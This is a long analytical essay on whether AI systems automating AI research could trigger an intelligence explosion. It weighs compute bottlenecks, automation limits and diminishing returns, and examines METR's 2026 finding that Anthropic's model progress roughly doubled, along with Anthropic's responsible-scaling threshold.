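| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 1.998 |

In the last column, research effort never reaches 2, however many AI researchers the company runs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which column is closer to reality. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate how easily one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

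Much of the uncertainty is about whether experiments have to get bigger as the leading models grow, since a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, Chan and colleagues think the limited data are evidence against a software explosion. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI researchers could look for better ways to do it.

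Hardware can also limit how much a good idea helps. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for the first phase of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate the possible effect with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Making the algorithms a hundred times better leaves it at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use them fully.

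The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, cites OpenAI figures that fit the pessimistic case. Token use per researcher grew 124-fold, but the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. A shortage of compute for experiments would produce this pattern. However, AI did little of the work at the start, so total research labour grew much less than 124-fold. The experiments may also have improved, which the count doesn't measure.

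Companies could settle a good deal of this themselves by running experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for this, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute to see which makes more difference. That would be expensive. A cheap substitute is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

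### Training takes months

A large training run can take three months or more. If AI systems that do research improve only when a new model comes out, the feedback loop can repeat at most about four times a year. Ord's argument about generation times then applies, and growth can't reach infinity in a finite time.

Progress can still speed up even if the interval between models stays fixed. If software efficiency triples each year, it rises about 1.3-fold between training runs three months apart. If research became ten times as fast, efficiency would rise about 16-fold over the same interval.

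But the delay is a problem for the fastest forecasts. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, efficiency doubles about every two weeks by the time progress is ten times as fast as today. Six or seven doublings would then occur during a single three-month training run, and in the equation each one immediately adds to the research workforce. A more efficient way to run existing models would have that effect, since a company could run more copies the same day, but better training methods add nothing until someone has trained a model with them.

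Chan and colleagues suggest two ways around this. A company can keep improving the same model with further training after the main run, or use efficiency gains to shorten its training runs. In Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. Cutting a run from three months to one on the same hardware uses a third of the compute, which lowers the model's score by about 7 points, or half a year of progress at the recent rate. A company might well accept that to go through the loop three times as often, though nobody knows how far such workarounds can go.

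### Tasks that resist automation

If AI can do only some research tasks, people have to do the rest, and the slowest remaining step sets the pace. In Tadepalli's model, even unlimited AI labour can raise research effort to at most

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-s)}$$

times what the human researchers would achieve alone. Here *α* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *s* measures how far extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. The table compares his value for *s*, 0.61, with a stricter case in which extra work on one task never makes up for another.

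| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling with *s* = 0 | Ceiling with *s* = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | about 130,000 |

The first row uses Anthropic's own figure for the share of its research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision in August 2026. This share of work only roughly corresponds to a share of tasks. At that level, the human steps hold research back severely. Going from 90% to 99% speeds research up far more than going from 0% to 50%, so the objection is strong today but could weaken quickly.

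Research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, is the usual candidate for the last step that needs people. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies whose findings differ. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025) found that AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. Trehan and Chopra (2026) studied four attempts to have AI do research by itself and found weaknesses in both taste and execution. If Trehan and Chopra are right, execution still needs people too.

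OpenAI's records of everyday research work also seem to be evidence against full automation. The company published a chart of how often its models completed internal research tasks, grouped by how long each would take a person. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam noted that the models finished only 86% of the shortest tasks, those under 15 minutes, without human help. He put the 80% time horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, at about 15 minutes for the first seven months of the year, and July was no better than the average. METR had estimated three hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's own tasks.

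If a model succeeds at 86% of 15-minute tasks and failures are independent, it would get through an eight-hour day of 32 such tasks without help less than 1% of the time. Naam concludes that AI is not close to running research projects of weeks or months alone. That seems right for mid-2026. The flat trend in the success rate is weaker evidence, because people give better models harder tasks, and that alone could keep the rate steady.

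Predictions about which tasks will resist automation have a poor record, though. In 2025, Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reported that on METR's test of AI research tasks, models beat people who had two hours but fell behind when both had longer. It also quoted Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who thought models were very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on their own. By 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, where the aim is to get the highest possible score, but still did badly at complex debugging.

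Research taste may be improving too. Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next step in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. However, choosing a sensible next step is easier than choosing a research programme, and Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

If AI gets much better at some parts of research and not at others, progress may come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the compute, making the improvable part ten times more efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times more efficient, and making that part a thousand times more efficient raises the overall gain only to about 2 times. Someone watching the early stage might mistake the rapid acceleration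 for the start of an explosion.

### Each gain costs more than the last

In fields such as agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, steady progress has required ever more research. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that AI follows the same pattern. According to a summary on Noahpinion, they show that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of the feedback loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

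This objection is weaker than it sounds, because ideas also get harder to find in the models that predict explosive growth. What matters is how much harder they get. The rise in compute needed per point is also partly a result of how the ECI is scaled. If capability on the ECI rises with the logarithm of compute, each point takes about 17% more compute than the one before, even when nothing has gone wrong.

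Chan and colleagues reply that the workforces in the older fields grew slowly. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. They expect that once AI does all the research, the current pace of efficiency gains will expand the automated workforce by that much in months or years. So the diminishing returns that slowed drug development might not slow AI.

Naam doubts that a larger workforce would achieve so much. He reviewed experiments in which many AI agents worked in parallel and found that, in the clearest results on hard problems, gains grew with the logarithm of the number of agents or more slowly. If output grew with the logarithm, going from a thousand agents to a million would only double it. Chan and colleagues assume in their calculation that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Under that assumption, the same increase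 would make progress about 16,000 times as fast.

Neither figure is very believable as a description of AI research. The experiments Naam cites measure how much adding agents helps with harder problems, whereas a research company has thousands of separate problems, from faster code to cleaner data. Naam accepts that doubling the number of agents can double the output when their jobs are independent. His evidence is strongest against the idea that enough of today's models working together would produce a conceptual breakthrough.

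### Attempts to measure the loop

Cunningham and colleagues avoid modelling each bottleneck separately by estimating how much of a gain survives one trip round the loop. They define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that continues without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Better algorithms make AI more capable. From Epoch's data, they estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.
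2. More capable AI adds to research effort, by some percentage for each ECI point. Nobody has measured this percentage well.
3. More research effort produces better algorithms. Both have roughly tripled each year, which implies that doubling the effort eventually doubles the efficiency.

For the loop to sustain itself, the 4.5 points in the first step must double research effort in the second. Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by roughly 15%.

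Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which implies a recent productivity gain of about 9% per ECI point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, so the real gain is probably smaller. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

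Whether the loop is strong enough depends a lot on the inputs. The table multiplies the three steps together to get the loop's strength, and the threshold is 1. The first row is Cunningham and colleagues' case, and the other rows each change one number in it, using estimates that they cite.

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| AI makes staff 4 times as productive | 0.56 |
| AI makes staff 2 times as productive | 0.28 |
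| AI makes staff 1.4 times as productive | 0.14 |
| 4 times, but labour is only a third of research input | 0.19 |
| 4 times, and algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.2 |

The figures 1.4 and 2 are the ends of the range from a METR survey of technical workers. The fourth row uses an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models, and it allows for productive staff still needing compute. The last row uses a higher estimate of algorithmic progress by Anson Ho of Epoch, which reverses the conclusion. However, research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would mean a lower return on each input and a weaker loop.

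Naam's estimate, which he calls tentative, is more pessimistic. He calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. He starts from the gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's real research tasks, then argues that a huge rise in AI activity has brought only a small rise in useful work, and that each further gain in capability takes far more training and computing time. Two rows of the table fall inside his range, so someone could accept Cunningham and colleagues' method and still reach Naam's answer by trusting the staff surveys less or treating labour as one input among several.

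A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress while companies keep adding hardware. If we replace *r* with the strength of the loop in the previous section's formula, software progress would eventually run 2.3 times as fast at 0.56, but only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast at Naam's figures. A straight line that ignores the loop would therefore be only a little too low if Naam is right, but far too low, even without an explosion, if the first row is right.

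Both estimates also describe the past, and the loop may be changing quickly. Anthropic's survey figure for coding rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If its models gained ECI points at Epoch's general rate of 14 a year over that time, research effort grew by about 14% per point, just under the threshold. This is an upper estimate, because the surveys exaggerate and coding is only part of research. But averaging over 16 points hides most of the recent rise. Chan and colleagues also think AI's help hasn't reached the threshold yet and is probably approaching it.

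Cunningham and colleagues also describe an economic feedback loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This loop could push total feedback above the threshold even if the software loop alone fell short. They leave it out of their estimate, partly because large economic feedback loops take longer.

### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, expects the remaining gap to close suddenly, citing progress in mathematics. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI did so well because it is extremely persistent and can connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He also argues that AI overtakes the best people within a few years wherever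 it can practise thousands of times and check its answers.

Patel says AI research has the same properties. AI already works about ten times as fast as a person and doesn't stop at night or at weekends, so each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human researcher.

Naam agrees with much of this. He expects AI to far surpass people in chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming, where a computer can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers almost perfectly. The two disagree about whether AI research is one of these fields.

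Some parts of AI research can be checked automatically. For example, a program can time a piece of code to see whether a change made it faster. But checking a formal proof takes little compute, while testing a new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips. Patel's analogy is therefore a good reply to the objection that some tasks resist automation, since taste might improve with enough practice. It is a weak reply to the objection that compute for experiments is scarce, because researchers who work 50 times as fast would only run out of it sooner.

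Fast progress on AI research might also fail to carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy, and think a narrow acceleration is more likely to come first. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why training data might cause such a split. Models can make their own training problems in mathematics, but Chan and colleagues note that feedback in biology may have to come from slower and more expensive real-world tests. The narrow progress could still spread if AI researchers found a way for models to learn from much less data.

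### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. Most expected AI to move gradually from helping with code to doing research by itself. They disagreed about what would follow, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

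These numbers are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most didn't take part. Ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations or professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme, and another seven had written papers on related topics. The split between companies and universities could mean that company researchers know more about the technology, or that people who expect explosive growth are more likely to work at companies.

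In a METR pilot study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median AI expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts differ less than they appear to, because an AI could build its successor without human help and still take as long as people do now.

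## Whether AI progress has already sped up

If AI systems already do enough research to speed up AI progress, the measured trends should have become steeper. The public trends did become steeper in 2024, but AI gave researchers little help then. Most of the evidence for a later speed-up comes from one company, Anthropic.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year compared with 8 before. Growth in time horizons sped up by about as much at around the same time, from threefold to tenfold a year (*METR Time Horizons*).

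That post attributes the speedup to reinforcement learning, which companies had only begun to use on a large scale. AI's help with research is a poor explanation, because METR's trial a year later found that AI tools still slowed developers down. The pace of progress can therefore double without a feedback loop, and a second doubling wouldn't prove that a loop exists.

Since then the public trends have stayed close to straight, with the ECI rising about 14 points a year up to September 2026, but revenue still appears to be accelerating. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share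 of the total was rising. That shift can make total growth accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate. If one company earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. A chart of the best AI models can bend upward for the same reason when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

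### Where to put the break

To measure a change of pace, researchers can fit two straight lines that meet at a break:

$$y(t) = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t-k)$$

Here *y* is a model's score, *t* is its release date and *k* is the date of the break. The slope is *b* before the break and *b* + *c* after it, so the new pace is (*b* + *c*)/*b* times the old one. For any *k*, a standard fit finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* with the smallest errors. A computer can also try every possible *k* and keep the one that fits best.

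That search will find a best-fitting break even if the data are only random noise around a straight line. A break is more convincing if the researcher had an independent reason to expect it on that date.

The choice of break date matters most when only a few models follow it. Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) scored well above the earlier trend on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The new slope is 1.86 times the old one if the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), but 4.28 times if it is placed at the next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

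A simplified example shows how one model can do this. Suppose scores have been rising by one point a month, and the newest model lands six points above the line. The slope from the break to that model is then

$$1 + \frac{6}{w}$$

times the old slope, where *w* is the number of months between them. With the break two months back, progress seems to have become four times as fast. With the break six months back, it seems twice as fast, and with the break a year back, 1.5 times as fast. All three numbers describe the same jump.

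Taken literally, a slope 4.28 times the old one means that Anthropic made about eight and a half months of ordinary progress in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. That may describe those two months fairly, but it is a bad basis for a forecast, because a company that trains one unusually large model gets a jump in capability and may then go back to improving at the old rate. Telling whether Anthropic's pace had changed would require results from later models.

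### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had access to those later models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and, if so, how much of the acceleration came from AI.

METR's team was equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews, and Anthropic gave it a wide range of internal records. The list that thezvi reproduces includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and surveys of how much AI helped each team. Anthropic's two leading specialists in measuring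 the acceleration met METR's team often. But Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free in this work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

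METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Epoch dates the first speed-up to April 2024, and most of METR's baseline period falls after that, so METR is describing a second one.

Most of the public evidence is from AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

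The public hasn't seen three of the models behind this estimate. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express reports that their training runs ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October. Because they came after Mythos Preview, they help to show whether it was a single jump. If Anthropic had returned to its old pace after Mythos Preview, the ratio measured from Opus 4.5 would have shrunk from 1.86 to about 1.35 by October, by the arithmetic of the simplified example. Even the bottom of METR's confidence interval is well above that.

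The result depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Rodriguez says that almost every version still came out near two when METR tried different statistical methods, changed which benchmarks it used and left out particular models.

### Compared with other companies

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offers two readings of the gap.

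One possibility is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the old slope too shallow and the ratio of the new slope to the old one too large. If the new slope is right, the old one would only have to be 36% steeper for the ratio to drop from 1.9 to 1.4. In that case, some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration is catching up with companies that had been improving faster all along.

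Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Tuning raises scores more than it raises ability, so the rivals' past progress would look faster than it was. The pooled data would then understate the acceleration, and Anthropic's own series would measure it better.

Public data can test this only in part. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it. Whichever reading is right, a doubling at Anthropic doesn't mean a doubling across the industry. Epoch's public trend stayed nearly straight, and OpenAI's internal index has risen only about a sixth faster. Epoch can't test unreleased models, which may explain part of the difference at Anthropic, but OpenAI's index covers its internal models too.

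Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by a different method. He points out that Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. If the fit allows for a jump at that point as well as a change of slope, the new slope is only about 1.4 times the old one. This is a good objection to the benchmark evidence, but AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the benchmark scores are just the main evidence Anthropic left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

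### Why training compute doesn't explain it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause of faster progress, though it would be the simplest explanation. Anthropic certainly trains its models with more compute than it used to, but its training compute was also growing before October 2025. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the old slope already includes the effect of steady growth in training compute. Training compute would make the line steeper only if it started growing faster.

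It would have to grow much faster. In the industry figures from Genewein and colleagues, effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, including a threefold gain from algorithms. Doubling the pace means multiplying it by 11.25², or about 127. If algorithms kept to their old rate, training compute would have to grow

$$\frac{11.25^2}{3} \approx 42$$

times a year. METR had figures for training compute in many parts of Anthropic's work, and growth of that size would be hard to miss. A smaller increase could still have contributed, but METR says that growth in training compute didn't speed up at all in a way that caused the acceleration.

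Ord's objection is compatible with this. Companies don't spread their training compute evenly over their models. A company whose total compute grows at a steady rate can train several modest models and then a very large one, which would jump above the earlier trend.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. Suppose that means 80% of the extra speed. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI's help, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace.

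METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. The remaining reasoning partly relies on eliminating other causes. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that none explains why it has lasted. Researchers also described how AI had changed their work, and one said that people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

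Rodriguez adds that the acceleration began in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and if these explain much of the initial change, its timing is little evidence that AI caused it. The better argument is that progress stayed fast through 2026 while Anthropic used AI more and more.

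Human researchers are still in charge of the work. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, and that it can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. But they reported "signs of life" in several areas.

The main challenge to the 80% concerns experiment compute. METR's confident statement is about the compute that trains models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers much faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more hardware for experiments. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

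$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,E^{0.45}$$

where *L* is research labour, from people or AI, and *E* is experiment compute. If Anthropic raised only its labour, it would need about 3.5 times as much to double software progress. If it raised both, doubling each would be enough, and labour would account for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. As a rough check, 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

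Whether this counts against the feedback loop depends on why Anthropic added the hardware. If it did so because AI researchers could make good use of more experiments, AI is still the underlying reason for the acceleration. But the loop then needs money and chips in each cycle, so it could slow down when the supply of chips does. That makes it closer to the economic loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe than to an explosion in software alone.

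METR found no major bottleneck in sight for the next 12 months, including in experiment compute. This is some evidence against the shortage described in the previous section, though METR has little confidence in the finding. METR does see a significant risk that further progress will speed up AI development again.

### METR's reasons for doubt

The team at first thought a large acceleration would be surprising. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute, so other inputs would have to grow very fast to double the pace. After eleven weeks, most of the project's staff accepted the estimate of about a twofold speedup, but they still disagreed among themselves.

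METR gives several reasons why its estimate could be too high:

- Causes other than AI may explain more of Anthropic's research progress than METR assumes, which would make the effect of AI smaller.
- AECI consists mostly of tasks with answers that a program or a language model can check. Progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.
- Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

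It also gives reasons why the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, so an average over the year could understate the current pace. Automating more of the research could speed it up again. Growth in AECI has also sometimes understated growth in what AI achieves in the world. In mathematics, for example, AI's benchmark scores haven't risen much faster than before, yet AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades.

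Scores are also approaching the maximum on the benchmarks, where small differences have a large effect on estimated capability. In the formula behind the ECI, going from 95% to 97.5% on a test raises the estimate more than going from 50% to 60%. A few badly written questions can therefore shift a strong model's estimate by as much as a real improvement would. This makes the latest estimates less precise, but not clearly too high or too low.

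### What Anthropic's staff report

Staff estimates of their own productivity gains are far higher than twofold. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees who used the best internal model in October said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount.

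METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, its coarse answer options and its framing of the question. METR's own research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Very large answers from some people can also inflate an average. A forum commenter, wunan, cites an Anthropic system card (the technical report that comes with a model) in which heavy users of AI reported a median speed-up of 2 but a mean above 3 for this reason. An average of 12 could be inflated in the same way.

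It isn't always clear what the number means, either. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that a literal fourfold uplift would have to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding, and considers that very unlikely. An employee who finishes a coding task in a quarter of the usual time might honestly answer "four" but mean much less than a fourfold uplift across all their work.

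Code output is easier to count. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output. Others at METR disagree with him, and his result depends mostly on the assumption about quality, which may not hold because AI can produce a lot of code that a person would have written in fewer lines or not at all.

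A controlled experiment would be better than polls or line counts, but METR has had trouble running one, partly because developers are reluctant to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, add that a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably changed who took part in METR's second trial. It is also hard to say how much time went into each task when people run several AI agents at once.

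The staff's answers and the benchmark scores conflict less than it seems at first. In the Greenblatt model, 12 times as much labour with experiment compute on its old path makes software progress about 3.9 times as fast. Software is only one part of overall progress. If it supplied 45% of the old pace, as the figures from Genewein and colleagues imply, the overall pace would be

$$0.55 + 0.45 \times 3.9 \approx 2.3$$

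times the old one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction and finds that a doubling of progress would need researchers to work perhaps ten times as fast. So a twelvefold gain would be consistent with METR's finding. That doesn't confirm the polls, because a gain of fourfold would give an overall pace of about 1.5, which is also inside METR's range.

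### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a formal reason to measure all this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets it when two conditions hold:

1. The company observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
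2. This is plausibly the result of AI automating research and not of faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The policy compares the past year with the fastest sustained stretch of progress, which is a stricter baseline than the one METR used, Anthropic's average pace since March 2024. But the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic only expects, so the company could meet the threshold before any model shows the full doubling.

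In its August public risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic had also become less confident in this judgment, because scores on its tests of research ability were close to the maximum and the tests no longer registered improvements.

The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that version's central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought the estimate more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and two is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the data could hardly settle whether Anthropic had exceeded two. METR's *Review of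 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's estimates later rose. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer unreleased models. The three estimates draw on largely the same series of scores, so they aren't independent.

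The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads under supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This is evidence that people have handed over more of the work, though Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The share doesn't measure speed. An AI could lead a quarter of the projects and finish them no sooner than people would have. AI could also have sped up research a good deal before February while leading almost none of it.

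In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that in a later version, Anthropic says it has now crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, had written in a post after METR's report that many of its conclusions matched his own. In the same post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

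Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate the speedup. Investors may like to hear that the pace of progress has doubled, which is a reason to be wary of the claim so close to a stock-market listing. But crossing the threshold also requires Anthropic to have stronger protection against theft of its models and to monitor its own AI development more closely. A company that wanted to avoid those requirements would have kept its estimate below two for as long as it could.

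### A faster line or the start of a curve

If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, several shapes of growth could fit that ratio. The table compares three invented histories, measuring progress since the break in months at the old pace. In the first, the pace rises to 1.9 at the break and stays there. In the second, it starts at 1 and rises by 0.15 every month. In the third, it stays at 1, but one model in the fifth month brings a jump worth 10.8 months.

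| Months since the break | Faster line | Curve | One jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.4 | 8.7 | 16.8 |
| 12 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 16.8 + 6 = 22.8 |
| 18 | 34.2 | 42.3 | 28.8 |
| 24 | 45.6 | 67.2 | 34.8 |

After one year, all three have made the same progress, 1.9 times what the old pace would have produced. The curve then pulls ahead of the faster line, by the equivalent of eight months of progress at the old pace after 18 months and almost 22 months after two years.

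The scores from within the first year could in principle separate them, but the margin of error is too large. On the curve, the average pace is 1.45 in the first half of the year and 2.35 in the second, a difference of 0.9. A slope measured over half as long, from half as many models, has a margin of error nearly three times as large (2^1.5, or about 2.8). METR's interval for the full year extends roughly 0.65 on either side of its middle, so the interval for half a year would extend about 1.8, twice the difference between the halves.

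The three unreleased models make the single jump unlikely to be the full explanation. There is little evidence to decide between a steady faster pace and a curve. METR's remark that some growth rates have recently risen again favours the curve. So do the estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 from September to November, since estimates of a steady pace should drift up and down as new models arrive, not climb. But three overlapping estimates could easily climb by chance, and the first was only a minimum.

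Even the faster line would require AI's contribution to keep growing. In the growth equation, a one-time increase in research effort speeds up progress only for a while, because faster progress also makes ideas harder to find more quickly. Growth then falls back to the old pace unless research effort also grows faster than before. Anthropic's human workforce can't easily grow that fast, so if AI is the cause, a steady pace of 1.9 would mean that AI adds more to research each month. The trend curves upward if AI's contribution grows faster than the problems get harder, and it bends back towards the old slope if that contribution levels off.

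## What secrecy hides from outside forecasters

METR's case that progress at Anthropic has sped up relies partly on models that nobody outside the company can test. Forecasters who rely on public data have the same problem with every leading developer. They can see what a company builds and sells, but much less of how it makes its next model.

| Outsiders can't see | What they can look at | What that leaves out |
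|---|---|---|
| Internal models | Released models | Anything a company has trained but not released |
| Training compute of closed models | Data-centre power, chip sales, revenue | How a company divides its chips between training, experiments and customers |
| New algorithms | Papers, open models, falling prices | Methods that no rival has copied yet |
| How companies staff research | Job adverts, headcounts, company surveys | How much of the work AI does |

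AI companies used to publish more about their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the amount of computation used to train it. The company's 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld both, along with details of the hardware and training data, citing competition and safety.

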